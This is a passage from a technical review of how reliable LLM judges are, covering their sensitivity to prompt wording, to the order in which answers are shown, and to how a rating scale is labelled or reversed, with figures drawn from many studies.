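Subasic and colleagues also argue that the problem persists in newer models, but they support this by comparing GPT-5.1's scores with GPT-4o's. That comparison measures how closely the two judges agree, not how much GPT-5.1's verdicts change when the prompt changes.

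In Yagubyan's prompt test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases, two with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three with its GPT-4.1-mini. If the cases were independent, a 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 49%. But both judges saw the same ten questions, so the 20 cases provide less information than independent ones would. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately, which makes changes more likely than in an ordinary evaluation.

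Yagubyan calls the two prompts semantically equivalent, but they differ in substance in both the step-by-step instruction and the criteria for judging. The first prompt lists quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness, while the second's only criterion is which response better satisfies the user's request. Either difference could have changed a verdict, so 5 in 20 is not a usable estimate of the effect of rewording.

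### Agreement with human labels

Another way to test prompts is to compare the verdicts each one produces with human labels. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people with experience in the field and 15 language models to write prompts for judging search results. Each wrote one prompt for each of three tasks, and 72 of the 90 prompts were usable. GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.2-3B and Mistral-7B then used these prompts to judge passages that human assessors had already graded.

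The table gives GPT-4o's average agreement with the human labels, with the standard deviation across prompts and datasets.

| Task | Prompts by language models | Prompts by people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not (kappa) | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.31 |
| Relevance from 0 to 3 (kappa) | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| More relevant of two passages (share correct) | 0.85 ± 0.02 or less | 0.58 ± 0.37 |

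With human-written prompts, agreement varied least on the 0-to-3 task for all three judges, although the paper's text describes that task as the most sensitive to prompts. For LLaMA and Mistral, agreement on the task was so close to zero that it had little room to vary.

The large spread for human-written prompts probably reflects a few that failed completely. If the best of them did about as well on the pairwise task as the model-written ones, a standard deviation of 0.37 means that at least one scored below 0.1. A score that low suggests a broken prompt more than an unlucky choice of words. The people who wrote these prompts worked independently, so their prompts also differed in content, and one person included worked examples. The experiment closely resembles two research teams each writing their own judge prompt.

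Opposite flips also cancel out in the average rate of agreement with human labels. If a new prompt turned ten verdicts out of 100 from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but only 80% of the verdicts would match those from the old prompt. A change in accuracy therefore gives only a minimum for the number of verdicts that changed.

In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran a more controlled test with human labels. They kept the relevance rubric byte-for-byte identical and changed only the text around it, using three wrappers at each of five politeness levels, from blunt to extremely grateful. Eight judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, graded search results from 0 to 3.

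For six of the eight judges, average kappa at the rudest and most deferential levels stayed within 0.023 of its value at the neutral level. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained about 0.05 at both extremes. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 0.047 at the most deferential level because one wrapper cut its kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. The other two wrappers at that level, which a classifier rated as equally polite, did not reduce it. An evaluator who happened to write the wrapper that lowered kappa would have got a much worse judge, with no obvious reason to suspect it.

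DeepSeek's gain doesn't mean that it became better at judging. With neutral wording, its average score was 0.54 points above the human average, and both extremes of tone made it stricter. Zhang and Li describe such shifts with the formula

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

where Δ is the gap between the judge's average and the human average under neutral wording, and D is the change in the judge's average under the new wording. A negative A means that the judge has moved closer to human strictness, so agreement should rise. If Δ is 0.54 and a wrapper lowers scores by 0.20, A is −0.20. For a judge that was already 0.10 too strict, the same wrapper would give an A of +0.20, and agreement should fall.

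Across seven judges, A and the change in kappa had a rank correlation of −0.68 when the researchers calculated them on separate sets of queries. The rude wrappers also discouraged explanations, so they changed more than tone.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from the scoring method. A rigid scoring program will mark a right answer wrong if the model gives it in an unexpected form. If some prompt templates lead to unexpected forms more often than others, accuracy will appear to depend on the template.

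"Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs" tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers in two ways. The first used rigid methods: answer extraction, word overlap and, for multiple-choice questions, a comparison of the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The second used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge to compare each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

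Model rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means every template produces the same ranking.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, where the rigid method already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, using the judge made almost no difference. This supports the explanation that the gap comes from rigid methods missing correct answers written in another form.

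Three human annotators checked 3,600 of the answers, and their majority labels agreed closely with the judge's (kappa 0.92). According to the human labels, at least one of the 12 templates still changed whether the model's answer was correct on 27% of the questions, and on GPQA Diamond the share was 48%.

The objection concerns the model that answers the questions. In the notation of the first section, Hua and colleagues varied x, the material under judgment, and kept the judge's template T fixed apart from small adjustments for each benchmark. As a check, they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini, which changed the judge model M but not T. Their results show that a judge with one fixed prompt can recognise the same answer in many forms. They did not test whether another judge prompt would have given different verdicts. The judge's task was also easy, since it only had to match an answer to a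 known one.

A similar objection could still apply to tests of judges, because a strict parser can make a change in format look like a change of verdict. This affected one result in *JudgeSense*. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave malformed replies to 33% of calls in one half of the template pairs and 12% in the other. The result did not count towards the average because the model's repeat agreement was too low. Malformed replies cannot explain the coherence result, because they made up at most 0.8% of any judge's replies on coherence.

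### Do human annotators change their answers too?

People also change their answers when an instruction is reworded, so some sensitivity in a judge is normal, but the model judges that Subasic and colleagues tested changed theirs considerably more. The researchers gave their reworded prompts to ten freelance annotators, who rated 650 items, with at least three annotators per item. Agreement across wordings, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.80 among the annotators and averaged 0.40 for the model judges. They also cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72.

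In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) studied a wider range of edits. They asked people and five open-weight models to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it, using a base instruction and nine variants for each task. Ten people answered each combination of text and instruction, and no one saw more than one version of a task's instruction. Each model answered 100 times. The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match, to measure how far the distribution of answers under each variant differed from that under the base instruction.

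The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't show that people are more sensitive, because most of the human figure is likely to be sampling noise. Small samples produce divergence by chance, as the previous section showed for templates with few repeats, and there were ten human answers for every hundred from a model. Even a variant that changed little more than a conjunction gave a divergence of 0.31 to 0.32 for people, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the models.

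The standard deviation across edits was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the type of edit affected the models far more. Noise in the human data could hide some real differences between edits, though.

Li and colleagues therefore ran significance tests on the human answers. In the offensiveness task, five of the nine variants changed the answers significantly, including a reversed list of labels, new label sets and added definitions. In the emotion task, three of nine did, including new label names and a request to be careful. The conjunction edit had no significant effect in either task. Some annotators may have stopped reading the instruction once they knew the task, which would make people look more stable than they are.

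## How much does the order of the two answers matter?

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order. On one set of 1,000 pairs, three judges changed their verdicts on 14%, 33% and 91% of the pairs when the order was reversed. The size of the effect depends on the judge, the task and how close the two answers are in quality. The position a judge favours can also change from one task to the next.

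### The swap test

To run a swap test, an evaluator sends the judge the same two answers twice, reversing their order the second time and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. A judge that decides on content should pick the same answer both times, so the letter it gives should change from A to B or from B to A. If the template allows ties, the two replies can combine in nine ways, which *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) sorts into three groups.

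| Replies in the two orders | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A then B, B then A, or a tie both times | Consistent |
| A both times, or A once and a tie once | Favours the first position |
| B both times, or B once and a tie once | Favours the second position |

Published rates differ in how they treat pairs on which the judge chooses an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Shi and colleagues count these pairs as inconsistent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts only pairs on which the judge picks the same position both times, which gives a lower rate for the same replies.

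As in tests of rewording, some mismatches between the two orders are random variation between calls. To measure this variation, Shi and colleagues sent each prompt three times at temperature 1. On MT-Bench, where the judge had to choose A or B, GPT-4 gave its most common reply to a prompt 97% of the time on average. With two possible replies and three calls, that average implies that about 9% of prompts produced a 2:1 split and that two identical calls agreed about 94% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts matched across the two orders on 82% of pairs, so order seems to account for about 12 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement.

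### Early results

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges gave the same verdict when two answers swapped places. They made the test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice, which produced pairs that even people sometimes could not tell apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the order changed the verdict, all three mostly favoured the first answer, and Claude-v1 did so on 75% of all pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues also showed that year, in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, that swapping the answers could change the verdict.

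A year later, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found very little position bias. The study compared 30 models' answers to questions in ten Indian languages and repeated a tenth of the comparisons, nearly 2,000, with the answers in the opposite order. GPT-4-32K and the human raters were both over 90% consistent on average. Many of the comparisons were easy because they matched strong models such as GPT-4o against weak ones such as Llama-2 7B, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2023 result.

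### Close answers flip most often

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on 2,400 pairs from MT-Bench and 1,120 from DevBench, a software development benchmark. On MT-Bench, consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was higher when the two answers differed more in quality, and prompt length had almost no effect.

However, part of that relationship results from how they measure the quality gap. They define the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and they count every inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge is consistent on a share c of pairs, the win rate can therefore be at most c/2 away from 50%. If a judge were inconsistent on every pair, the measured gap would be zero even if one model's answers were far better.

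Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this problem by using human ratings to measure the gap. Six judges compared 200 school texts from the CLEAR corpus, choosing the one in each pair that students would find easier, and 200 student essays from the ASAP 2.0 corpus, choosing the better one. The table gives consistency on CLEAR and, for both corpora, the share of inconsistent pairs on which the judge favoured the first position.

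| Judge | Consistent, closest quarter of pairs | Consistent, widest quarter | First favoured, CLEAR | First favoured, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

All six judges were less consistent on close pairs, and the same was true on the essays. Some of the two GPT models' inconsistency is random, because their output is not fully deterministic.

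Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text i beats text j at

σ(θ_i − θ_j)

where σ is the logistic function. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly |θ_i − θ_j|. A flip between two nearly equal texts therefore barely affects the estimated strengths, while a flip between two very different texts affects them a lot.

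The results fit this argument. Across the 12 combinations of judge and corpus, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the widest pairs but at only 0.25 with consistency on the closest. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on just 22% of all CLEAR pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated about equally with the human one, at 0.68 and 0.69. But this holds for rankings built from many comparisons in both orders. Inconsistency is still a problem for an evaluator who needs the verdict on a particular pair, and for one ranking models of nearly equal quality, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge.

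### How often current judges fail the swap test

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. (This is a different team from the one behind *Second-Order Response Laws*.) Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These rates include mixed ties and ordinary variation between calls, so they overstate the effect of order alone.

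The same researchers built an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from a single model. Judges were roughly 200% more inconsistent on the hard set, where the answers were closely matched. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the 13 general-purpose models tested, failed on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Human raters did no better, with an inconsistency rate of 33% on complex tasks.

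In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, eight judges had an average swap error of 31.4%, and the lowest for any judge was 24.4%. The same judge can also vary widely between datasets. GPT-4o-mini picked the same position twice on 78.7% of pairs in WP-Bench, one of the datasets in the long-form study, but on 30% of the summary pairs described next.

### The favoured position depends on the judge

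In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction and strength of position bias for three judges. The judges compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders at temperature zero and could declare a tie.

The researchers' model separates two quantities. For a pair of summaries X and Y, θ is the judge's preference for X on content, and β is the pull of the first position. The log-odds of choosing X over Y are then

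- 2θ + 2β when X comes first
- 2θ − 2β when X comes second

Adding the two lines and dividing by 4 gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. An evaluator who uses only one order measures only θ + β, and cannot distinguish a preference for X from a preference for whichever answer comes first.

| Judge | First position twice | Second position twice | Other mismatches | Total of 1,000 pairs | Estimated β |
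|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 | −2.35 |

A negative β means the judge favours the second position. If two summaries were equally good and the judge did not call a tie, the statistical model predicts that DeepSeek would choose the first one 45% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 1%. The interval for DeepSeek's β includes zero, so DeepSeek may have no position preference. Haiku would be evenly split only if, without the position effect, it would prefer the first summary by odds of about 110 to 1.

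All three judges used a single template that asked for one letter and no explanation, so Haiku's figure may not hold for a template that asks for reasons first. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining judges with opposing biases so that the biases cancel. But these three all lean towards the second position, so averaging their verdicts from one order would still favour the second answer.

Judges differ in which position they favour. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which tests judges of recorded speech, Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first recording on all five criteria, while SpeechJudge favoured the second. SpeechJudge's accuracy differed by 29.4 points depending on whether the correct recording came first or second. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining judges' verdicts with human ones, estimates a separate position effect for each judge and finds that the effects differ in size and direction.

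The same correction therefore won't work for every judge. Adding 0.57 to β would roughly cancel GPT-4o-mini's bias on these summaries, but it would leave most of Haiku's bias in place and increase the bias of a judge that already favours the first position. A correction fitted to one judge may also fail when the task changes. On inconsistent pairs, GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text 97% of the time on CLEAR and 3% of the time on ASAP. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second position on MT-Bench and slightly favoured the first on DevBench.

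The cause remains uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text. Left-to-right processing alone cannot explain whether a judge favors the first or the second answer, since models that share it lean in opposite directions. Differences in training could explain why judges differ from each other but not, on their own, why the same judge reverses between tasks, so the prompt or the material must also play a part.

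### Judging both orders

Zheng and colleagues proposed the remedy that evaluators still use. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. If the two verdicts differ, the pair counts as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, applies this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

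The rule can be applied without knowing which position a judge favours, and it prevents a consistent preference for one position from deciding the winner. It doubles the number of calls and can discard most of the verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts were mismatched on 908 of the 1,000 summary pairs, and the rule would turn all of these into ties, but the human raters' scores for the two summaries were equal in only 14.7% of cases. Most of Haiku's ties would therefore result from its position bias and be weak evidence that the summaries were equally good.

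Zheng and colleagues also describe a method that needs fewer judgments, in which the judge sees each pair once, with the positions assigned at random. Over many pairs, neither model gains an advantage from its position, but each verdict still depends on the order that the pair happened to get.

### How a weak preference becomes a 2:2 tie

Some evaluators collect more than two votes. Suppose a judge votes four times on a pair, twice in each order, and an answer needs at least three votes to win. In each column below, the judge chooses the better answer 60% of the time on average. The columns differ only in how much position affects its choice. The first and last columns come from an example by Feng and colleagues.

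| | No position effect | Moderate effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the better answer when it comes first | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Chance of choosing it when it comes second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Better answer wins | 0.475 | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| 2:2 tie | 0.346 | 0.390 | 0.640 |
| Worse answer wins | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Accuracy if a coin toss settles ties | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.680 |

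In the last column, the better answer always gets both votes when it comes first. When it comes second, it loses both votes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes the four votes a tie. The judge prefers the better answer, but the effect of position hides that preference in most groups of four votes.

More votes would eventually reveal this preference, because the better answer receives 60% of them on average. At temperature zero, more votes would not help, because the judge's 0.2 chance of choosing the better answer when it comes second would become 0, and every balanced set of votes would end in a tie.

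The table also shows that the effect of position bias on accuracy depends on the tie rule. If a tie counts as no decision, accuracy falls from 0.475 to 0.360 as the bias grows. If a coin toss settles each tie, accuracy rises slightly, because the bias turns some wrong verdicts into ties and half of those tosses give the right verdict.

### Changing only the tie rule

Feng and colleagues found the same dependence in real votes when they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0. For each of 40 answer pairs, they collected eight groups of four votes at each temperature. Each group used two randomly drawn templates and showed the answers in both orders with each template. The share of groups that split 2:2 rose from 19.06% at temperature 1 to 38.75% at temperature 0.

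| Tie rule | Estimated effect of cooling on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as no decision | −1.88 points | −14.43 to 10.68 |
| A coin toss settles a 2:2 tie | +7.97 points | −0.87 to 16.81 |

Changing only the tie rule moved the estimated effect of cooling on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points, with an interval from 1.68 to 18.01. The shift is half the increase in ties because a coin toss picks the right answer half the time. Both intervals in the table include zero, so these votes alone are not enough to tell whether cooling helped or hurt accuracy. The effect of the tie rule appeared again with new calls and on 200 new items. For Gemma4-31B-IT, whose ties rose only from 6.88% to 7.81%, the tie rule changed the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

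Position bias produced nearly all of Qwen's ties at temperature 0. In 905 of the 929 ties across five sets of votes, Qwen chose the answer shown first in all four calls. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 added ties mostly on pairs where Qwen had only a weak preference at temperature 1. The share of ties rose by 36.8 percentage points on those pairs, compared with 0.7 points on pairs where Qwen had clearly preferred the correct answer.

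Whether the extra ties are worth having depends on what a missing verdict costs. When ties counted as no decision, cooling reduced wrong verdicts by 12.8 points and increased missing ones by 14.7. If a wrong verdict costs 1 and a missing one costs c, the estimated change in cost is

−0.128 + 0.147c

which is negative whenever c is below about 0.87. An evaluator who can send undecided pairs to a human rater for a small fee would therefore prefer the cooled judge. The evidence is firm only for c below 0.165, because the sample was small.

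### Templates that change how strongly position counts

A template can change a judge's position bias without changing its average verdict. Suppose one template leads a judge to choose answer X with probability 0.6 in either position. Another leads it to choose X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second, which also averages 0.6. Averaging over both orders hides the difference between the templates, but the swap test, which calls the judge once per order, shows it clearly.

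| Result of the swap test | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 52% | 34% |
| First position both times | 24% | 63% |
| Second position both times | 24% | 3% |

The mismatches are random and split evenly between the positions under the first template, but almost all of them favour the first position under the second template. This difference between templates is the interaction component described earlier, which was almost as large as the prompt component for Qwen at temperature zero.

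When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency across the two orders rose from 23.8% to 56.2%. The share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, while the share favouring the second rose from zero to 28.7%. Part of its apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". The same change barely affected GPT-4, whose consistency went from 65.0% to 66.2%.

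Feng and colleagues deliberately changed the bias by adding a clause that favoured the second position, and Qwen's ties moved towards that position. An earlier intervention of this kind had failed to meet the success criteria they had set. Wording may also have contributed to the reversals that Brocai and Becker found, because the prompt templates for their two corpora were very different. The CLEAR prompt had one short question, while the ASAP prompt had a list of criteria and a full source article.

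Adding worked examples to a prompt can make a judge less sensitive to wording but more sensitive to the order of the answers. In an exploratory test on 152 items, Feng and colleagues compared six paraphrased templates with six that contained examples. With examples, Qwen's prompt component fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but its order component rose from 0.098 to 0.167, and 2:2 ties rose from 27.9% to 36.9%. An evaluator who tested only paraphrases would have concluded that the examples made the judge more reliable.

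Examples had the opposite effect in the test by Zheng and colleagues, where adding three examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. The two tests used different judges, examples and answers, so neither result predicts how examples will affect another judge. An evaluator who adds examples to a pairwise template, or changes it in any other way, needs to run the swap test again.

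## What happens when the rating scale is relabelled, reordered or reversed?

Reformatting a five-point scale changes many individual scores, mostly by one point, but usually has little effect on how well the scores track human ratings. As in a multiple-choice question, the judge has to pick the level whose description best fits the answer being graded. Each level also has a label, usually a number, and a position in the list. Neither should affect the score, but a judge may favour the number 4 or the last level in the list, regardless of its description.

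The table shows four ways to rewrite a scale while keeping the same five descriptions.

| Edit | The scale as the judge receives it |
|---|---|
| None | 1 = very poor, 2 = poor, 3 = fair, 4 = good, 5 = excellent |
| Reordered | 5 = excellent, 4 = good, 3 = fair, 2 = poor, 1 = very poor |
| Relabelled | E = very poor, D = poor, C = fair, B = good, A = excellent |
| Renumbered | 2 = very poor, 3 = poor, 4 = fair, 5 = good, 6 = excellent |
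| Reversed | 1 = excellent, 2 = good, 3 = fair, 4 = poor, 5 = very poor |

An excellent answer still earns a 5 on the reordered scale, but it earns a 1 on the reversed one.

### Reordering and relabelling the levels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges, run at temperature zero, score responses from four datasets: 2,780 from BiGGen Bench, 2,001 from FLASK, and 320 each from MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench. The original prompt described the score levels in order from 1 to 5. The researchers then listed them from 5 to 1, shuffled them, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench.

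| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Shuffled | Letters E to A | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of these changes were small. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, Qwen3-8B's scores moved by 0.53 points on average, including those that did not change. The 46.2% that did change therefore moved by an average of 1.15 points, so at most 15% of them can have moved by more than one point. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives at most 22%.

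The judges' correlation with human ratings barely changed, and it often rose. Two of the datasets have human ratings, giving 40 combinations of judge, edit and dataset, and the correlation changed by less than 0.05 in 39 of them. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 raised it in eight cases out of ten, while Roman numerals lowered it in seven out of ten. On BiGGen Bench, listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet its rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.509 to 0.522. GPT-4o's rose from 0.567 to 0.584.

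Li and colleagues conclude that evaluators should consider unconventional scales, such as descending order or letter grades. Their evidence for this is weak, because the gains are only one or two hundredths and they report no confidence intervals. They also never gave a judge the original prompt twice to compare the scores, so the percentages in the table include any disagreement that repeating the same prompt would have produced.

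A stable correlation can hide changes in the scores themselves, which matter to an evaluator who, for instance, keeps every answer rated 4 or higher. If a new layout turned many 4s into 3s, this filter would discard far more answers, even if their ranking stayed the same. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that changing the rubric altered the ratings given by typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The ranking of the texts stayed stable, as did the results of repeated calls.

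### Judges that favour particular numbers

Renumbering a scale keeps the order and direction of the levels, so any effect must come from the numbers. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) numbered the same five-point scale in four ways and had small open-weight models rate the coherence of 1,600 news summaries. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings.

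| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |

These shifts are much larger than those from reordering, and the two models do best on different ranges. Smaller Qwen models tended toward the number 2. They gave it the highest probability on the 0-to-4 scale, where it is the middle level, and it was their most common score on the 2-to-6 scale, where it is the worst level. However, the program recorded any unreadable reply as the lowest level, so some of the 2s on the 2-to-6 scale may be failures to answer.

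Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this attraction directly, by asking models to pick a random whole number from the range of the scale. They then corrected each score's logit (the raw value that the model turns into a probability) by adding

λ × log(U(y) / P(y))

where P(y) is how often the model picks the number y, U(y) is how often it would if all numbers were equally likely, and λ is a strength fitted on labelled examples. If a model asked for a number from 1 to 5 picks 4 half the time, the logarithm is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, and the correction makes a score of 4 less likely.

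The correction worked best when the random-number prompt also contained the judging instructions. Averaged over five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, this version raised rank correlation with human coherence ratings from 0.344 to 0.380, but barely changed it for helpfulness ratings (0.130 to 0.138). The bias towards particular numbers differed between models, tasks and ranges, so an evaluator cannot measure a judge's bias once and use that measurement to correct all its ratings.

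### Reversing the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the rating scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. A reversed score s converts back to the original scale as 6 − s, or as 11 − s on a ten-point scale. They ran each judge twice on the original scale and once on the reversed scale, all at temperature zero.

Suppose a judge rates the coherence of one summary and gives these numbers.

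| Call | Number given | On the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 4 | 4 |
| Original scale, repeated | 4 | 4 |
| Reversed scale | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

A judge that followed the descriptions would have answered 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to 4. This item therefore counts as a match for repeat agreement and a mismatch for reversal agreement. The deficit is repeat agreement minus reversal agreement over all items. It is the corrected score from *JudgeSense* with its sign changed, so a larger deficit means more sensitivity to the direction of the scale. A 3 on the reversed scale converts to 3, so even a judge that ignored the reversal would match on every item it rated 3.

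The study covered seven judges and five benchmarks. MT-Bench used a ten-point scale, which makes exact matches rarer, so its deficits can't be compared with those on the other benchmarks.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
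| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Thirty of the 35 deficits exceed 0.02, the threshold Kim and colleagues chose for an effect large enough to matter in practice, and 25 of those have a 95% interval above zero. The four open-weight judges ran on the full benchmarks, but the three proprietary GPT judges seem to have had far smaller samples. Their agreement rates on JudgeBench are all consistent with about 60 scores, and in a sample that small, one score changes the rate by almost 0.02.

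The results for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 show why the repeat matters. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, their reversal agreement was nearly equal, at 0.808 and 0.819. But Gemma reproduced its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so Gemma's deficit is four times as large. Scoring each summary once on each scale would show about a fifth of the scores changing with either judge, but most of those changes are ordinary variation for GPT-5.4 and effects of the scale for Gemma. GPT-5.4's noisiness shrinks its measured deficit somewhat, as explained earlier for erratic judges, but with a repeat agreement of 0.862, the deficit could still have been far larger than 0.042.

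The repeats also provide a rough baseline for the reordering study, which lacked one. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o-mini changed 5.8% of its scores when it received the same prompt again, and Qwen3.5-27B changed 13.5%. If GPT-4o is about as consistent as GPT-4o-mini, order accounts for most of the 23.6% of its scores that changed. Kim and colleagues tested no judge closely comparable to Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear how much of its 46.2% was noise.

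Six of the seven judges had their smallest SummEval deficit on consistency (whether the source article supports the summary) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge is steadier when it can check an answer against a text, but safety is a counterexample in their BiGGen Bench results, where it was among the most affected abilities despite fairly explicit criteria.

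### Is a reversed scale a fair paraphrase?

Reversing a rating scale so that 1 is the top mark, as in German schools, does not in principle change the judge's task, because the prompt states what each number means. But most rating scales in a model's training text give the best work the highest number, so the judge has to go against that pattern to use a reversed scale. A wrong score might then come from misapplying the scale rather than from uncertainty about the answer.

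In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave typed decision models two options, each with a name and a written definition, and then swapped the names. Swapping 0 and 1 changed 6.5% of 1,200 decisions by a model called Laya, while swapping "yes" and "no" changed 76.9%. For Jev, a commercial model, the figures were 2.1% and 32.5%. These models therefore handle swapped labels well unless the labels already mean something. The numbers on a quality scale do have a customary direction, though presumably a weaker one than "yes" and "no".

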